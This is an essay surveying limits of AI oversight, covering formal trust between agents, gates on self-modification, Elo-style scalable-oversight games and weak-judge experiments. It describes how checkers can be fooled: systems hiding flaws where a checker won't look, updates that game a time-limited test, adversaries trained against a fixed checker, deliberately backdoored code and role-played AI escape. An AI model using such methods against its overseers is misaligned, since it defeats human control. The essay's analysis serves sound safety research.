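If each AI in a line trusts its successor only because the successor uses a weaker formal system, the line loses strength at every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for ways round this in a 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, which pass their important properties on to their successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which an endless line of agents can each justify switching on the next and none falls below a set strength. It calls these constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour.

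These endless lines of agents appear to conflict with Alexander's result that every chain of endorsement ends. Alexander says that similar endless chains by other logicians work only in languages weaker than the one in the theorem. This probably applies here too, because each agent only has to trust its successor to achieve a goal, which is much less than trusting everything the successor might assert.

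### Trusting a successor one cannot simulate

In the theorem, A can reason about B's code without running it. A real overseer can't run a much more capable system in every possible situation. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on *Vingean reflection*, which they named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They start from the principle that an agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly.

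*Vingean reflection*, a page on LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't foresee its moves against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and be effective at it. Although they were weaker players, they were justified in trusting Deep Blue to play well in general, but it could still have made a bad move.

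Abstract reasoning can establish more about some properties than others. The MIRI agenda compares a military drone with an artificial general in charge of a whole war. Existing verification methods could help ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be a different kind of problem, because its job is to invent strategies that nobody expects.

If agents no longer need a reason to trust their future selves, they can put tasks off forever, a problem *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's agent leaves it to tomorrow's, trusting it to press the button. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A line of checkers could fail like this if each passed a doubtful output to the next and trusted it to do the inspection.

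*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept the second's judgement that a particular action is justified, which is easier than giving the second general permission to act. Many oversight plans already work this way, with the system proposing actions and the checker deciding which ones go ahead.

### Two devices that each try to infer the other

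Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern formal proof. David Wolpert found a similar limit on any way of getting information, including observation, prediction and memory. His 2017 paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, defines an *inference device* as anything that one can set up with a question and that then answers yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

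Wolpert proves that no two devices can infer each other's answers if every way of setting up one is compatible with every way of setting up the other. Suppose we ask Bob, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and ask Alice, "Is Bob's answer no?" Bob is right only if the two answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

Each time, exactly one of them is right. If we repeat the questions many times, their success rates must add up to 100%, so if Bob is right 90% of the time, Alice is right only 10%. Faster computers or different laws of physics wouldn't change this. The definition is also lenient, because it counts even answers that are right by accident.

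A device *strongly* infers another if it can also choose how the other is set up. A checker that could feed a system any input and always answer correctly about the response would meet this definition. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if the way one is set up restricts the other. If one device strongly infers a second, and the second strongly infers a third, the first strongly infers the third, so strong inference is a partial order. Ordinary inference isn't a partial order, because a device that infers a second doesn't always infer a third that the second infers.

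At most one side of an oversight arrangement can have this kind of complete knowledge of the other, and Wolpert's theorem doesn't determine which side, if either, has it. The theorem has little effect on a checker whose questions don't involve its own verdicts, such as whether a program contains a known type of bug. It applies directly when the answer depends on what the checker will do, as with whether a system will hide a flaw wherever the checker isn't going to look.

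### Trust without certainty

Endorsement covers everything a system would assert, which is far more than a checker usually needs. Suppose a checker is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 assertions and the errors are independent. It can reasonably rely on any one of them, but the chance that all 1,000 are true is only about 37%. Alexander's theorem doesn't apply to a checker that accepts a small risk on each assertion, or to epistemic dominance, which doesn't require proof.

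Löb's theorem may not block trust of this kind. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. The MIRI agenda, however, reported that many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. Both can be right, since a logic that escapes Löb's theorem may still not work.

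Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to modify its later self. In their most realistic version, the agent must know what rule its later self will follow and how good the best available choice will be, but not which choice that is. They compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A real checker that could assess a smarter system's choices that well would have little need for these proofs.

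More recent work starts from approximate trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with a self-improving AI's approximate trust in its successor over a limited horizon. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a mentoring programme, describes a project that treats human progress and AI progress as two *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with more thought. The project studies when one should trust the other, which is close to the question a human overseer faces.

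### Judging one change at a time

A checker can also avoid endorsement by judging each output separately. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that each change a system makes to itself should come with a proof that it preserves the required properties. The checker then only has to verify that proof, as Lean's checkers do.

The drawback is that the checker will turn down some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a gate must always decide whether to accept an update to an AI, it can't accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on the update itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The problem remains even if the gate can make random choices and is allowed to err up to a third of the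 time.

This is much less worrying for safety than for progress. A gate that rejects everything never lets a bad update through, and a gate that accepts only updates with valid proofs is equally safe and more useful. The second gate will still reject some improvements, but an overseer can often accept that.

Developers more often address this by testing each update for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then find an improvement whenever a finite list of proposals contains one, but "improvement" now means a higher score on the limited test. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true score. For instance, each update might make an AI perform slightly better during the hour that the gate tests and slightly worse afterward. The gate would correctly approve each update by the standard of its test, but the AI would get worse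 overall.

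## Turning a ranking into a chance of catching errors

Even when a checker outranks a system on a well-chosen measure, the overseer still needs to know how often it will catch the system's mistakes. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turn the gap between two players into the chance that one beats the other. If C is the checker's rating and S is the system's, the checker's chance of winning a contest is

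1 / (1 + 10^((S − C)/400)).

| Checker's rating minus system's | Checker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| −400 | 9% |
| −200 | 24% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +100 | 64% |
| +200 | 76% |
| +400 | 91% |

The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions. Only the gap matters, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes nothing.

A statistician collects the win rates between many pairs of players and finds the ratings that best reproduce them. This assumes that all the players can be placed on a single scale of strength. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, the formula gives A 100 to 1 odds of beating C, even if A and C have never played.

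### Wins that form no ladder

The clearest exception comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but these adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network for its response to a position but couldn't read its weights.

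The best adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, a threat KataGo fails to detect. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way, unaided.

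The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo. But the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results. Suppose three players form a circle in which each beats the next 97% of the time, and all pairs play equally often. The best-fitting ratings are then identical, so the formula predicts 50% for every pairing and is off by 47 percentage points each time.

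KataGo's developer added positions based on the attack to its training, and the retrained network stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing as the defence, and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. They also had an adversary and KataGo take turns adapting to each other for nine rounds. The final network held off most earlier adversaries, but a new one trained with under 5% as much computing won 81% of games when the network used a moderate amount of search. Changing the network's architecture didn't remove the weakness either.

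The defences did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. But a May 2024 network that examined about 65,000 positions per move still lost 56% of its games to a new adversary. The tests didn't include later networks, so they don't show how a current version would do. In ordinary play, the best human still needs a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, won two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin wasn't confident that he could do so consistently.

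The Go result suggests that a weak checker built for one job might reliably catch a system that is far better at everything else. It also suggests that a checker with a very high rating might fail against a mediocre system that had trained against it. A rating earned against ordinary opponents is poor evidence of how the checker would do against such a system.

### Separate ratings for the checker and the system

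In 2025, Engels and three co-authors used Elo ratings to study oversight. In each of their games, a Guard plays the checker and a Houdini plays the system, which tries to get past the Guard. They ran the games with up to 14 language models and gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A model that is good at deceiving may be poor at detecting deception, and a single rating would hide the difference.

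They compared these task ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Like a capability index, Chatbot Arena gives each model one number, though the votes partly reflect which style of answer people like. The general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. A version of GPT-4o had the highest, so all the models are well behind today's.

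Engels proposes that a task rating depends on the general rating *g* in three stages:

- Below some threshold *g*₁, the model can't do the task at all, and small gains in general ability make no difference.
- Between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂, the task rating rises by a fixed amount, α, for each general point.
- Above *g*₂, the model already does the task as well as anyone can, and the task rating stops rising.

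A counting game shows all three stages. Two players take turns removing between one and four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token, then answering each of the opponent's moves with enough tokens to bring the two moves to a total of five. The language models wrote programs to play the game. Ratings were roughly level among the weakest models, rose among those in the middle, and levelled off among the best, because their programs had found the winning strategy and even a much smarter model couldn't do better.

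The four oversight games gave different slopes.

| Game | The checker's job | Checker's rating as general rating rises | System's rating as general rating rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Choose between two answers after hearing a case for each | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
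| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to expel a player, hoping to catch the one who secretly removes a villager each night. General ability helped the villagers more than it helped their enemy. The Debate row describes results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On BoolQ, another question set, both lines were mostly flat.

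Backdoor Code looks worst for oversight, but the system's rating rises there because stronger models program better, not because they conceal faults better. They produced more faults that worked, but a working fault from a strong model was no harder to spot than one from a weak model. In Wargames, a third model narrates the story and decides who won, so the flat line may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

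### How a checker can be behind and still win

Suppose a checker has a general rating of 1,000 and the system has 1,400. The Elo formula, applied directly to those ratings, would give the checker a 9% chance of winning. But if on this particular task the checker is rated 200 and the system 100, the checker wins 64% of the time. It still loses more than a third of the contests, which would be far too many if each loss were a dangerous output.

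The slopes determine how the checker's chance changes as both models improve. Say that each gains 400 general points, so the general gap between them stays at 400. If the checker gains half a task point per general point and the system gains a quarter, their task ratings become 400 and 200, and the checker's chance rises to 76%. If the slopes are swapped, both task ratings reach 300 and the chance falls to 50%.

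These predictions have the same weakness as the Go ratings. Engels gave the models written instructions to behave deceptively but didn't train them against a particular checker. A system trained against its checker might win much more often than its rating implies.

### Oversight in several steps

Nested oversight splits a large capability gap into smaller ones by having each supervised model go on to supervise a slightly stronger one. The smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

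Suppose the general gap is 400 points and both task ratings rise by one point for each general point. If the two models had equal general ratings, the checker would be 400 task points ahead in one version of the game, and neither role would have an advantage in another.

| Number of steps | Checker's role has a 400-point advantage | Neither role has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% per step, 58% overall | 24% per step, 6% overall |
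| 3 | 82% per step, 56% overall | 32% per step, 3% overall |

Two steps work best in the first version, and adding a third makes the result slightly worse. In the second version, extra steps only add chances to fail. Engels proves that, with these slopes, a single step is always best when the two roles are evenly matched. So nested oversight works best in games that already favour the checker.

Engels then used the fitted lines for the four games to project the chance of success across a 400-point general gap, choosing the best number of steps for each game. The projected chances were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fall as the gap grows. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. In the other games, a checker that played at random would almost never win.

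These success rates are projections. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 general points apart, so a 400-point gap extends the lines beyond the data. The projection also assumes that the lines never level off and that the steps are independent. But a flaw missed at one step could make the next checker worse, or a later step might expose it.

Even a much higher success rate might not be enough, because a company would have to repeat the process for new systems. If each attempt at oversight succeeded 90% of the time, the chance of having no failures would fall to about half after six or seven attempts. At 99%, it would fall to half after about 69 attempts.

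The theory covers only cases where the system has the higher general rating. Engels considers oversight unnecessary if people have a trusted checker that ranks above the system. That makes sense if they let the checker do the work instead. If they keep using the system, perhaps because it costs less to run, they still face the problem of informed oversight. Even with a higher general rating, the checker may not know which obscure book the system copied.

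Engels's own results also count against the assumption. In Backdoor Code, the system's line rises faster and eventually crosses the checker's. Suppose the system's role gives it a 150-point task advantage at some general rating that both share. If the checker then gained 100 general points, each worth a quarter of a task point, it would still be 125 task points behind and would win only 33% of the time.

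### Experiments with weak judges

Weak-to-strong experiments test whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained larger models on answers from smaller ones and found that the larger models could become more accurate than their supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks.

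| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The supervisor was "weak" in that it was small, but it had already trained on the tasks and at first did better on them than the strong model it supervised. The strong model improved partly by drawing on what it already knew and partly by learning new things from the supervisor. After this training, it scored 71.9% on the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct answers got right.

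This result is encouraging for training because a model can outperform the flawed supervisor that trained it. It is only indirect evidence about checking, because the experiment measured how well the strong model did after learning from the supervisor, not how many of the strong model's mistakes the supervisor could find.

Experiments with debate and *consultancy*, in which a judge hears from only one adviser, come closer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two from 2024. Khan and colleagues made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with stronger advisers because those advisers were more persuasive on either side. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use AI. In that setup, with weak AI models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage overall. It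 helped when the stronger model's preferred answer was wrong and hurt when that answer was right.

In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two studies with human judges, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that had got three of the four right when asked directly. People averaged 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, and also did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

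The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Each of 106 freelancers saw an AI's answers to 48 questions, of which 75% were again correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, which was not a significant difference. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent this.

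A comparison group of ten people used the web but saw no AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. With only ten people this may be chance, but seeing the AI's answer first may have stopped some capable people from finding its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the earlier trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable assistant outscored it by about 10 points. On the specialised exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. Doing so would raise their score without anyone catching a mistake by questioning the assistant, and it would help less as models come to know everything their users know.

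They raise a similar doubt about Engels's Debate result. Better judges won more often, but the questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so a strong judge might have already known the answers and learned nothing from the debate.

If a system is right 75% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 75% of the time. A checker that catches 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones would be equally accurate, but it would cut the wrong answers that get through from 25% to 10% of all answers. The confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found makes people act more like the checker that approves everything.

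### Checking without being able to solve

Lean's proof checkers can verify proofs they could never find, but language models are much less dependable at judging ordinary answers. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program even when they can write a correct one. So a model that can solve a problem can't necessarily check someone else's attempt, and one that can't solve it has even less basis for judging the attempt.

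Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of 39 others on difficult questions from 14 fields. The judges marked written answers as right or wrong using their own knowledge instead of an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family. The small model had scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. If 41% of its written answers were also right, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong ones. The written answers were probably right less often, because guessing is harder without options, so the judge probably missed even more errors.

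The same judge accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version. The judge gave a higher mark to the worse model, whose mistakes were more like the judge's own.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because strong judges resemble strong models, which deserve high marks. But after accounting for the models' accuracy, each judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. The bias extends to models from other families, so using another company's model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem.

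Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. If both are right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions by chance and both be wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement. An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The measure is 0 if the models agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Goel and colleagues refined it to account for whether two models choose the *same* wrong answer and how confident each one is.

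An invented example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. A system answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Two possible checkers answer the same questions, and each objects whenever its own answer differs from the system's. For simplicity, assume that a checker never catches a mistake on a question it gets wrong itself, and that people fix every mistake it catches.

| | Checker X | Checker Y |
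|---|---|---|
| Own score on the 100 questions | 88% | 92% |
| Wrong on the system's 10 mistakes | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong on the other 90 questions | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the system's mistakes caught | 80% | 30% |
| Mistakes left after checking | 2% | 7% |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
| Error consistency with the system | 0.08 | 0.76 |

Y scores higher than X and would rank above it on any index based on these questions, but it misses more than three times as many of the system's mistakes. If Y's mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, Y would have caught about 92% of the system's mistakes, leaving uncaught mistakes on fewer than 1% of the questions.

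X does raise ten times as many false alarms. People would have to look into 18 objections from X and only four from Y, so a busy team might prefer Y and think it more reliable. That could be a reasonable choice when mistakes are easy to fix later, but it would be a bad one when a single missed error could do serious harm.

Adding checkers helps only if they fail on different questions. A second checker that independently caught 80% of the mistakes X missed would reduce the remaining mistakes from 2% to 0.4%. If every added checker missed the same mistakes as X, the rate would stay at 2% however many the company added.

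The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 openly available models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The data come from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, so the trend may not hold for long pieces of work by current models. But Hong found in November 2026 that leading models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a related bias persists.

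Tseng and colleagues suspect that shared blind spots also explain KataGo's weakness. A program that learns only by playing itself never faces an opponent without the same blind spots, which may be why KataGo never learned to protect its rings of stones.

Planting known flaws in a system's outputs, the test suggested earlier for checkers, can miss shared blind spots because those involve mistakes the system makes without noticing, while the planted flaws are ones people already know about. An evaluator also needs a sample of the system's own mistakes, found without relying on the checker, such as by expert review, running the code, or waiting to see what fails. Twenty such mistakes would usually be enough to tell X from Y, since X should catch about 16 and Y about six. They wouldn't be enough to show that a checker is nearly perfect. Even a checker that caught all of 30 independently chosen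 mistakes could still be missing almost 10% of the system's mistakes overall, at the usual 95% confidence level.
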